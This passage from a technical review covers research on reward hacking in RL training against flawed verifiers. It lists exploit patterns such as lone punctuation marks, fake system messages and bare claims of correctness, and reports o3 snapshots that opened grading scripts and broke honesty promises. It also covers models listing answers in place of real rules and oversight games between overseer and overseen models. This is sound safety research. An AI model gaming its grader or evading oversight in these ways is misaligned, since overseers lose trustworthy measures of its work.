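where $f$ is the false-positive rate and $m$ the false-negative rate. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so only this gap affects learning, and random error multiplies the signal by $J$. (This is exact if the algorithm doesn't also divide by the standard deviation.) If $J$ is positive, the policy learns in the right direction, only more slowly. If $J$ is zero, it learns nothing, which is what happened when researchers flipped the rewards on half of the questions. If $J$ is negative, it learns to be wrong.

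In practice, random error can also lower the final result. A run with a fixed number of steps may end before the policy catches up, and a KL penalty can stop the policy short when the reward signal is weakened. The type of error matters too. In one experiment on code with $J = 0.3$, the policy finished at 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct programs and at 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

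When a verifier makes systematic false positives, training reinforces whatever feature triggers them, alongside real improvement. Early in training, the policy may have a lot to gain from real improvement. As it runs out of improvements it can make, training continues to reinforce the feature until it appears in every output. This would explain why gains come first and losses later.

Whether quality then falls or just stops rising depends on how the feature that the grader wrongly rewards affects the rest of the response. When Egashira and colleagues made an arithmetic checker accept near misses, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, so nearly all rewards were equal and learning stalled. They also planted keywords that guaranteed acceptance. Accuracy reached 85.6% with a perfect checker, but levelled off at 64.3% with a keyword that fitted easily into an ordinary worked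 solution. It fell to 0.6% with a keyword that belonged to a style in which the policy wrote code and made up its output.

### Errors that many prompts share

A policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns from one verdict affects its other answers. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this effect in a model small enough that they could compute the probability of every possible answer.

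The analysis starts from a known result about an ideal case. If training with a KL penalty reaches its exact optimum, each response has its original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled, where $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that, before training, 20% of a policy's answers are correct and accepted by the verifier, 10% are wrong but accepted, and 70% are rejected. If accepted answers earn a reward of 1 and rejected answers earn 0, then with $\beta = 0.5$ these shares become 51%, 25% and 24%. Wrong answers that the verifier accepts become more common, but correct answers grow by the same factor, so two out of three accepted answers are still correct.

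Real training departs from this ideal because prompts interfere with each other. Li and colleagues trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. Suppose the wrong answer it accepts for 7 × 8 is 53. If it rejects 53 on every other problem, training on those problems makes the model less likely to answer 53, including on 7 × 8. If it accepts 53 on every problem, training on each one makes the model more likely to answer 53.

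At the same false-positive rate, the outcome of training depended on how many problems shared an accepted wrong answer. Before training, wrong answers held about 13% of the probability on accepted answers. When the grader accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, training cut this share to 2.5%, and accuracy reached 97%. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16% on average, and accuracy reached only 84%. The second result varied a lot between runs, but the contrast was much stronger with GRPO. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems sharing an error no longer mattered.

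Two repairs to the verifier removed equally many errors, but one removed the shared error and the other removed scattered ones. Removing the shared error left the policy 8 percentage points more accurate than removing the scattered ones, and 38 points more accurate at a higher learning rate. The learning rate also affected whether exploitation ended above or below its starting level, so these numbers are unlikely to hold for larger models.

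The mechanism is still a reason to worry about language-model verifiers. If a verifier gives too much credit for a confident tone, it probably does so whether the question is about fevers, rashes or drug doses. The policy can then earn undeserved reward on all of these questions just by learning to sound confident.

Errors in software tests tend to be local instead, because each set of tests misses different bugs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 tasks with about three tests each, and compared it with one trained using about a hundred tests per task. After 400 steps, the weak tests had inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the two models differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks. The weak tests accepted wrong programs about as often at the end of training as at the start, and the untrained model already wrote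 such programs. Li and colleagues suggest that local errors may explain results like this, but they haven't tested the idea on real language models.

### The KL penalty as a brake

If quality falls once the policy has moved too far, a developer can penalise movement. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping early. The policy settled at a smaller KL divergence, but the gold score at any given divergence was no better than without the penalty. To use the penalty well, a developer has to know roughly where quality peaks, and nobody can observe that directly in an unverifiable domain.

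A KL penalty can limit reward hacking when the verifier is a language model. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier graded school mathematics with access to the correct answers. Without a penalty, the policy soon learned to get high scores through meaningless formatting. A KL penalty prevented the worst of this. An alternative that discourages steep changes in the reward also worked, and produced a better final policy.

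That exploit may have been easy to stop, because the original policy would hardly ever have written strings of stray symbols. A fluent answer with a false claim can be quite likely under the original policy, so the penalty does little to discourage it.

A strong penalty can also hold back real progress. In Li and colleagues' model, training had been suppressing the wrong answers that the grader accepted on only one problem. A strong penalty removed this benefit and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%.

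### Verifiers broken on purpose

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, looked for the grader defects that cause these losses. The task was to explain why a set of security rules had allowed or blocked an AI agent's action. Each case had ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data, and a good explanation cites the features that decided the outcome and no others. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered and score any explanation.

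The researchers damaged this exact verifier in seven ways and trained a four-billion-parameter policy against each version for 150 steps, while the exact verifier scored every response. Before training, they measured each version's *selection error*, the chance that it ranks the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. The policy's true score started at 0.731. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

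| What the verifier did | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Scored exactly | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Ignored irrelevant features if the cited ones settled the decision | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checked only for missing features | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| Checked only the words "allowed" or "blocked" | 0.453 | 0.714 |
| Misread each feature 5% of the time | 0.080 | 0.821 |
| Misread each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
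| Misread each feature 30% of the time | 0.351 | 0.641 |
| Used rules with one rule missing | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Could not tell some related features apart | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Had a language model read the explanation | 0.090 | 0.865 |

Training against the two verifiers that ignored irrelevant features led the policy to cite more and more features in its explanations, because extra features could raise the score but never lower it. In one run, the verifier's final average was 0.940 while the true score was 0.667. With the verifier that checked only one word, almost every response had the right word, so the rewards were equal and the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps.

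When the verifier randomly misread features at a rate of 15%, about 80% of explanations contained at least one misread feature, and the policy ended below its starting point. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that, for the same amount of misranking, verifiers that score too generously do 2.3 times as much damage as those that score too harshly. But that figure depends on weighting the selection error by the share of steps that changed the policy. Without the weighting, padding and 15% misreading had similar selection errors and did about equal damage. They differed more clearly in the scores a developer would have seen, which were below the true scores with misreading and near-perfect with padding.

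The verifier with a missing rule shows why some large errors are harmless. During training it scored explanations more than 0.3 too low on average but ranked them almost correctly. Under GRPO, scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 produce the same advantages as scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5.

The language model, Claude Haiku, was harmless for the same reason in the one run that used it. But its task was easy, because it only had to list the features an explanation cited. The exact program then determined whether those features mattered.

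When the researchers repeated the work with different software and a second model, the verifier that ignored irrelevant features did damage in all ten runs, but the damage clearly exceeded chance in only seven. The losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, far below the original 0.218, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

### How much misranking is too much

Differences in selection error may explain why these verifiers were harmless while training collapsed elsewhere. For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, the selection error is $(f + m)/2$, or $(1 - J)/2$. At the start of Zhou's self-play experiment, the arithmetic verifier accepted about 65% of wrong answers and rejected about 4% of correct ones, so its selection error was about 0.35. The story verifier that agreed with its reference 83% of the time had an error of about 0.17. Every verifier that did little harm in Arunkumar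 and colleagues' experiment had an error of 0.09 or below.

An experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey suggests a similar boundary. Training with verifiers that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was at the start, while training with verifiers that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If the verifiers were equally accurate on right and wrong answers, these figures correspond to selection errors of 0.19 and 0.08. The tasks differ too much for this to be a reliable threshold, but the results are consistent.

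The selection error can also grow during training. Zhou's verifier ended up accepting 91% of wrong answers. Even if it still rejected only 4% of correct ones, its selection error had risen to about 0.48, close to the 0.5 of a coin toss. Developers can check for this during training only if they know the true quality of some responses. For medical advice, the verifier would also have to determine which facts matter, which the exact program did in the security experiment.

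## Which verifier errors a policy finds first

The selection error counts all of a verifier's mistakes together, but a policy usually exploits one of them before the others. Which one it exploits first depends on the policy as well as the verifier. If the verifier would accept a blank page but the policy never submits one, the flaw doesn't affect training. A bad response that the policy writes constantly is also harmless if the verifier always rejects it.

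Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two rates into a number they call *exposure*. For any pattern that a bad response might follow, such as consisting of a single punctuation mark,

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

where $N$ is the number of responses in a training step, $p$ is the share of them that follow the pattern, and $f$ is the verifier's false-positive rate on that pattern. The result is the number of undeserved rewards the pattern should earn per step when training begins.

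Suppose a training step has 256 responses. A pattern that the policy produces 4% of the time and the verifier wrongly accepts 63% of the time is rewarded about 6.5 times (256 × 0.04 × 0.63). One that the policy produces 0.3% of the time and the verifier wrongly accepts 90% of the time is rewarded about 0.7 times. Training therefore reinforces the first pattern about nine times as often, although the second would look worse in a test of the verifier alone.

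### Predicting the first exploit

Lyu and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They used seven language models as verifiers. Although each verifier had the reference answer to compare with, several accepted responses that contained no answer, such as a lone punctuation mark, the opening phrase of a solution with nothing after it, or a bare claim to be correct. They measured how often each verifier accepted 14 such patterns on 471 problems.

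Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 responses followed any of the 14 patterns, so even a verifier that accepted every such response would have given fewer than 0.03 undeserved rewards per step. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of these so that each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They made three versions of the policy and rotated the percentages, so that every pattern appeared once at each percentage, regardless of how often the verifiers accepted it.

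The policy began exploiting the verifier in 12 of the 36 main runs, each of which lasted 300 GRPO steps. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs and was the policy's most common pattern in only two. Three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation.

The false-positive rate alone is still informative. In the 24 runs with the four main verifiers, an exploited pattern had a higher false-positive rate than an unexploited one about 94% of the time, and higher exposure about 97% of the time. Exposure was most useful for predicting which of several badly judged patterns the policy would exploit first.

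Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. The patterns that the policy exploited had earned between 234 and 804 rewards by then, so those that earned rewards faster were exploited sooner. The curve that Lyu and colleagues fitted puts the start at about step 41 for an exposure of 6.5 and around step 410 for an exposure of 0.7, which is well after these runs had ended.

Planted material made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, far more than a developer would let in by accident. In six further runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that the policy wrote one pattern more often and the verifier accepted the other more often, and they recorded their predictions before training. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would find first in all six runs. The table shows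 one run for each of the three pairs.

| Run | Pattern | Share of responses | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Step 60 |
| A | Claim of proof without working | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | Never |
| B | Lone punctuation mark | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Step 40 |
| B | Opening phrase only | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | Step 50 |
| C | Claim of proof without working | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Step 60 |
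| C | Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | Never |

Blocking a loophole with a rule may not stop a policy from exploiting the verifier. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one pattern automatically rejected. When they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first, it exploited another, starting only 10 or 20 steps later than before. When they instead blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, the policy exploited the same pattern as before.

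### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues sorted the problems by how many of eight attempts the untrained policy got right. The hard problems were those it solved once or twice, and the easy ones those it solved five to seven times. In each of twelve pairs of runs, the two runs differed only in which set they used. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the verifier on the hard problems and not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. The verifiers accepted the same share of planted patterns on both sets, 14.7%.

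Hard and easy problems differed in how many responses in each group the vulnerable verifiers accepted. On hard problems, they accepted only about one response in five early in training, so an accepted exploit stood out from its group and had a GRPO advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, they accepted almost two-thirds of responses, and the same exploit had an advantage of only 0.7 to 0.8.

An exploit also loses more when the verifier rejects it on an easy problem, because most of its competitors have been accepted. To gain on average, a pattern has to win acceptance more often than the policy's typical response does. Lyu and colleagues turn this into a second score,

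$$\frac{p\,(f - q)}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

where $q$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that the verifier accepts. Take a pattern with a false-positive rate of 63%. If $q$ is 21%, it does much better than the typical response and will spread. If $q$ is 64%, it does slightly worse, and training will gently discourage it no matter how often the policy writes it. This score separated exploited from unexploited patterns a little better than exposure did, mainly because it explains why common patterns went nowhere on easy problems.

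Difficulty may not be the whole explanation, because the problems in the two sets also came from different sources. But the arithmetic applies to any verifier, and it depends on how often the verifier accepts a response, not on whether the response is correct. A medical verifier that rejects nearly every response would create the same conditions as a hard mathematics problem. This is awkward for developers, who have good reasons to want strict verifiers and to train on prompts that the policy still gets wrong.

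### How a more accurate verifier can be easier to exploit

One verifier was a small reasoning model from DeepSeek, and another was a version of it that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to check mathematical answers. Fine-tuning had raised its accuracy on ordinary responses from 93.3% to 97.9%. Yet the policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs on hard problems, and the original in only one.

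Both verifiers graded the same three starting policies, so the difference must come from what they accepted. The fine-tuned verifier accepted a lone punctuation mark on 63% of problems and an opening phrase on 61%, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. Fine-tuning had improved the verifier's ability to compare numbers but made it worse at detecting when a response had no number to compare. Its accuracy figure could not have revealed this, because at the untrained policy's natural rate, a test set of 1,000 ordinary responses would contain about 0.1 examples of all 14 patterns combined.

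Egashira and colleagues saw the same reversal with planted errors. An accuracy test weights each error by how often it appears in the test set, whereas training weights it by how often the policy exploits it, which changes as the policy learns.

### When one exploit replaces another

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts only the first exploit. In run B in the table, the policy began submitting lone punctuation marks at step 40. Ten steps later it was also exploiting the opening phrase, and by the end of the run the phrase had replaced the punctuation marks. In a repeat of this run, the opening phrase took another 130 steps to appear.

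The same comparison within groups explains the takeover. At first, the verifier accepts about a fifth of responses, so a punctuation mark that it accepts 69% of the time scores far above average. As that pattern fills the groups, the average acceptance rate climbs towards 69% and the punctuation mark's advantage disappears. Genuine attempts at hard problems now score far below average, so training suppresses them. An opening phrase that the verifier accepts 86% of the time can still become more common, provided that the policy still writes it occasionally.

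In all six runs where a second pattern emerged, the verifier accepted it more often than the first. In run A, the first exploit lasted to the end. The claim of proof had a higher false-positive rate, but it disappeared from the policy's responses before training could reinforce it. So the verifier's worst flaw may matter most in a long training run, even if the policy starts by exploiting a different one.

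### What changes when there is no answer key

These experiments used a single small policy, 14 known patterns and planted flaws, and the 12 runs with exploitation started from only three policies. The verifiers also had the correct answers, so their failures were crude. Not all newer models share them. One 35-billion-parameter Qwen verifier from 2026 accepted a lone punctuation mark on 85% of problems, but another recent Qwen model with 27 billion parameters accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 1.5%.

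When the verifier has no answer key, a policy can easily find bad responses that the verifier will accept. In Zhou's self-play experiment, about half of the policy's responses before training were wrong answers that the verifier would accept. In practice, $f$ is hard to measure when the errors aren't obvious. Anyone can test a verifier on a punctuation mark, because it is clearly not a solution. But to measure how often a verifier accepts confident but mistaken advice about a feverish baby, someone first has to establish which advice is mistaken.

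The other factor, $p$, depends on what the policy can produce. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models a set of toy trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a general rule that explained the directions, such as "trains with a red car go east." The verifier was a logic program, not a language model, and it checked only whether the rule gave the right direction for each train. A model could therefore pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

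To catch this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and checked the same answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, while a list of names fails. GPT-5-mini took no such shortcuts at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all the models, 40 shortcuts came from the ten easier levels of the test and 458 from the ten harder ones. Some of the shortcuts were lists written to look like general rules.

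These models were being tested, not trained, so the counts show what they produce, not what a reward would reinforce. But if a policy that reasons for longer produces more shortcuts, it has more chances to find errors in the same verifier. The tiny natural rates in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues are therefore less reassuring, because their 1.5-billion-parameter policy may have been too weak to produce many shortcuts.

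Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of a model with the pipeline behind Olmo 3, an open model. They rewarded one copy using the original check and the other using the check with renamed trains. Although nobody had planted shortcuts in either copy, the first began using them partway through training and used them increasingly often, while the second hardly used them.

### From separate loopholes to a general habit

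A policy could also learn a more general strategy than exploiting any one loophole, by working out what its grader rewards and supplying it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking* and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

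Such a habit could spread without anyone rewarding it directly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that traits in a language model obey an equation that biologists use for natural selection. If a trait is something a response either has or lacks, and $T$ is the share of responses that have it, then one training step changes that share by

$$\Delta T = T\,(\bar{\omega} - 1)$$

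Here $\bar{\omega}$ is the average factor by which the step multiplies the probability of responses with the trait. If 4% of responses have the trait and the step makes them 10% more likely on average, the share rises by 0.4 percentage points. The trait can spread without causing the reward, as long as it tends to occur in responses that earn it. If no response has the trait, $T$ is zero and the trait can't spread. Exposure limits loopholes in the same way. Soubki and colleagues tested the general form of the equation on a half-billion-parameter model that earned rewards for correct arithmetic while a user suggested answers. The equation closely tracked changes in the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions.

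Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a collaboration with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses the same question with a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to develop a hypothesis about one possible pressure, the diversity of training. Under this hypothesis, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, and enough diversity lets it dominate by the end even if it was very rare at the start.

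Exposure gives some intuition for this. Suppose the loophole worth 6.5 rewards per step works in only one type of task. If the same 256 responses are spread evenly over 20 types, only about 13 come from that type, and the loophole's exposure drops to 0.3. Now suppose the policy tries to guess what the grader will reward in 0.5% of its responses, and 90% of those guesses earn a reward. That habit has an exposure of about 1.2 however many types of task there are, which is far below the loophole's exposure with one type but above it with 20. These numbers are made up, and a real policy might be much worse at guessing. Shared errors had a similar advantage over scattered ones in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment.

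It is hard to tell whether this happens in practice, because a model whose goal is to please its grader and one whose goal is to do the task well behave identically whenever the grader rewards good work. To distinguish the two goals, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed by training two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and the other's swapped these preferences. If the copies then behave differently, the direction of the difference shows whose preferences the model follows.

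The experiments used snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the effect of what the model had learned about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

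The same trend appeared, though more weakly, when the documents concerned trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its choices changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and the leadership. This makes it less likely that later snapshots were just more responsive to documents in general.

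The most direct evidence that a narrow exploit can become a broad habit comes from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. A version that others had trained to cheat on tests was measured on coding style, which had nothing to do with cheating. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with public snapshots of Olmo 3 from before and after its reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Yet Olmo 3 took the shortcut of listing trains by name in the tests by Helff and colleagues. A model can apparently learn to take shortcuts without becoming a reward seeker. The o3 result may depend on a scale or variety of training that Olmo 3 did not have.

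If a policy learns to look for its grader, how often it produced an exploit before training becomes a less reliable guide to which exploits it will find first. On evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 snapshots looked for the grader in up to a third of attempts, for instance by opening a grading script. A model that can read how it will be graded doesn't have to find loopholes by chance, so a sample of its outputs from before training may contain none of the exploits it later uses.

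## Larger verifiers and the capability gap

A more capable policy can produce more kinds of responses that might fool a verifier, but a more capable verifier accepts fewer bad responses. Both models tend to improve from one generation to the next, so it matters which effect is stronger.

In what Wang calls the *gap account*, exploitation depends on how far the policy's ability exceeds the verifier's. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that the problem "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". In the rival account, called the *verifier account* here, exploitation depends on how well the verifier separates right answers from wrong ones, and the policy's ability makes little difference.

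| Change | Gap account | Verifier account |
|---|---|---|
| Larger verifier, same policy | Less exploitation | Less exploitation |
| Larger policy, same verifier | More exploitation | Little change |
| Both grow by the same amount | Little change | Less exploitation |

Both accounts predict the same result in the first row, so an experiment that only enlarges the verifier can't distinguish between them. The last row matters most in practice, because Kenton and colleagues expect that developers may use each generation of models to train the next. This should work better each time if the verifier account is right, but only about as well each time under the gap account, provided the verifier doesn't fall further behind.

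### A formal model of the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to get past it. Each player has an Elo rating for its own role, and the probability that the overseer wins is

$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_m - E_o)/400}}$$

where $E_o$ is the overseer's rating and $E_m$ the other model's. Only the difference between the ratings counts. An overseer that is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

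A model's rating in a role depends on its general ability. The rating is flat while the model is too weak to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and is flat again once the model plays as well as the game allows. The slope of the line can differ between the overseer and its opponent, so even under these assumptions, equal gains in general ability preserve the balance only if they raise both ratings by the same amount. Suppose the two start with equal ratings and each gains 400 points of general ability. If both slopes are 1, the odds stay even. If the overseer's slope is 1 and its opponent's is 1.5, the overseer ends up 200 points behind and wins only 24% of games.

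Engels and colleagues estimated the slopes by having language models play four games. The overseer's slope was steeper in three games and flatter in the fourth, where one model hid a flaw in a program and another looked for it. They estimated that oversight across a 400-point gap in general ability would succeed between 9.4% and 51.7% of the time, depending on the game. The highest figure comes from a game in which a guess is right half the time.

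These players followed prompts and, unlike a policy in training, did not learn from one game to the next. So although the model makes the gap account precise, its percentages don't predict how long a training run can last.

### Better policies make better mistakes

How well a verifier separates right answers from wrong ones also depends on which model wrote the answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and check one another's solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which is easy to notice, while strong models tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

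Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking solutions too. On hard mathematics problems, though, their checking accuracy levelled off at about 65%, with right and wrong solutions weighted equally. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would presumably level off on harder problems.

If policy and verifier grow together, the policy's mistakes may therefore become harder to catch as fast as the verifier gets better at catching them. Zhou's self-play experiment is consistent with this. Each model graded itself, so there was no capability gap between policy and verifier. For models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the pass rate ended 53 to 64 percentage points above the true accuracy. By the end, the 4B and 14B verifiers were accepting 89% of wrong answers, and the 8B verifier 93%.

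The gap account predicts this, but the verifier account fits as well. Before training, the three verifiers had accepted 65%, 44% and 60% of their own policy's wrong answers, so the largest was not clearly better at grading the answers it was given. These figures also come only from policies with restricted reasoning, whose starting accuracy was between 18% and 42%.

### Twelve pairings of policy and verifier

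Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the accounts by training each of two policies against several verifiers. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the task was again GSM8K word problems. After brief training on 2,000 worked solutions, the smaller policy solved 33% of 200 test problems and the larger one solved 61%.

The eight verifiers had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Each received a problem and a solution, without the reference answer, and had to judge whether the final answer was correct. The verifier answered without reasoning first, and the reward was based on how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No". Wang trained the policies with GRPO and no KL penalty for 150 to 250 steps, with two to four runs per pairing.

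Wang measured each verifier's ability before training by its *AUC*, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUC is 0.5 for a verifier that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. For answers that are either right or wrong, AUC equals one minus the selection error that Arunkumar and colleagues used.

To measure exploitation, Wang first set each verifier's acceptance threshold so that it accepted 80% of right answers before training. If $f_0$ is the share of wrong answers above that threshold before training and $f$ is the share later on, the *fooled fraction* is

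$$h = \frac{f - f_0}{1 - f_0}$$

This measure is 0 if the verifier accepts no more wrong answers than it did at the start, and 1 if it accepts all of them. For example, the 3B Qwen verifier at first accepted 27% of the smaller policy's wrong answers. By steps 101–150 it accepted 86%, a rise of 59 percentage points out of a possible 73, so the measure was about 0.8.

| Policy | Verifier | AUC | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Fooled fraction | Step when it passed 0.5 | Accuracy at step 150 |
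|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 16% → 47% | 0.37 | 192 | 33% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 27% → 86% | 0.82 | 26 | 25% |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 28% → 76% | 0.67 | 44 | 30% |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 27% → 89% | 0.85 | 25 | 21% |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 45% → 91% | 0.83 | 39 | 11% |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 43% → 99% | 0.99 | 19 | 2% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 45% → 99% | 0.98 | 19 | 9% |
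| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.87 | 22% → 54% | 0.41 | 90 | 61% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.81 | 36% → 78% | 0.65 | 37 | 59% |
| 1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.70 | 55% → 99% | 0.98 | 30 | 47% |
| 1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.70 | 54% → 91% | 0.80 | 46 | 44% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.68 | 56% → 98% | 0.97 | 21 | 43% |

The step counts are averages from a statistical model that accounts for runs that never passed 0.5. In the first row, only one run in four passed 0.5, so the average of 192 is largely an extrapolation.

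The share of test answers that the verifier accepted rose in all 11 pairings where Wang logged it. But average accuracy never rose by more than 0.04 in any pairing, and it collapsed with the weakest verifiers. Even the best AUC in the table corresponds to a selection error of about 0.11, slightly above 0.09, the highest error among the verifiers that did no harm in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment.

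To test whether these small policies could still learn, Wang rewarded them for answers that were actually correct and left the rest of the recipe unchanged. The 1.5B policy gained 0.054 in accuracy, so for this policy the problem was the verifiers' rewards. The 0.5B policy gained only 0.022, which could be chance. We can therefore infer little about the verifiers from its failure to improve, but its collapse to 2% under one of them is evidence of a problem with that verifier.

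A developer watching the training runs could easily have missed all this, even with the answer key, because the accuracy of responses sampled during training rose in 11 of the 12 pairings. With the 3B verifier, the 1.5B policy's sampled answers became 23 percentage points more accurate by step 50, but its most likely answers improved by only 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. The policy had mostly become more consistent in giving the answers that were already most likely. The same happened when the policy was trained with true rewards.

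The accepted wrong answers were ordinary, fluent solutions. One was correct until its last step, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31. Wang classified 220 of these answers and found an incorrect setup in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28.

### What the pairings say about the two accounts

Exploitation was greater with lower-AUC verifiers, which favours the verifier account. Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between AUC and the final fooled fraction was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14).

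Wang had also chosen two comparisons in advance for which the accounts predicted different results. The first compared the 0.5B policy with the 3B verifier to the 1.5B policy with the 7B verifier. The 3B verifier had the larger advantage over its policy, both in size (6.3 times against 4.9) and in measured skill, so under the gap account it should have resisted being fooled for at least as long. Instead, its fooled fraction passed 0.5 at step 26, compared with step 90 for the 7B verifier, and ended twice as high. The second comparison showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

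However, the measured gap was

$$\text{gap} = \operatorname{logit}(\text{AUC}) - \operatorname{logit}(\text{policy's accuracy})$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. With two policies, the last term takes only two values. Among the seven verifiers paired with the 0.5B policy, the one with the highest AUC also has the largest gap, the second-highest has the second-largest, and so on. Only differences between the two policies can separate the accounts, and 12 pairings are too few for that. The gap's own correlation with the fooled fraction was −0.30, but the interval for the difference between the two correlations just reaches zero. For the speed of exploitation, neither correlation was clearly different from zero.

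The cleanest comparison in the table keeps the verifier fixed and changes the policy, which is possible for four verifiers. If the gap account is right, the larger policy should exploit each verifier more deeply. It exploited the 3B Qwen verifier less deeply (0.65 against 0.82), and there was little difference with the 1.5B Qwen and 3B Llama verifiers. With the 7B verifier, the larger policy looked slightly worse, but the difference disappeared once Wang corrected for right answers that the checking program had misread.

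A simple version of the verifier account doesn't explain this either. All four verifiers had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers, so if AUC on the policy's own answers were all that mattered, the larger policy should have exploited the verifiers more deeply. It may have exploited them less because it was right more often, so training had fewer wrong answers to reinforce.

The biggest limitation is that Wang tested almost no policies that were better than their verifiers, which is the case the gap account is mainly about. Only one verifier, Qwen3-0.6B, was smaller than its policy, and it solved 58.5% of the test problems, about as many as the policy did. Exploitation of this verifier began no earlier than with the 1.5B Qwen verifier, but both ended close to the maximum, so a larger effect could not have shown up. Wang had first tried a smaller model from the policy's own family, but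 its AUC was 0.58, below the experiment's minimum of 0.60. Verifiers that are much weaker than the policy also tend to be bad at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

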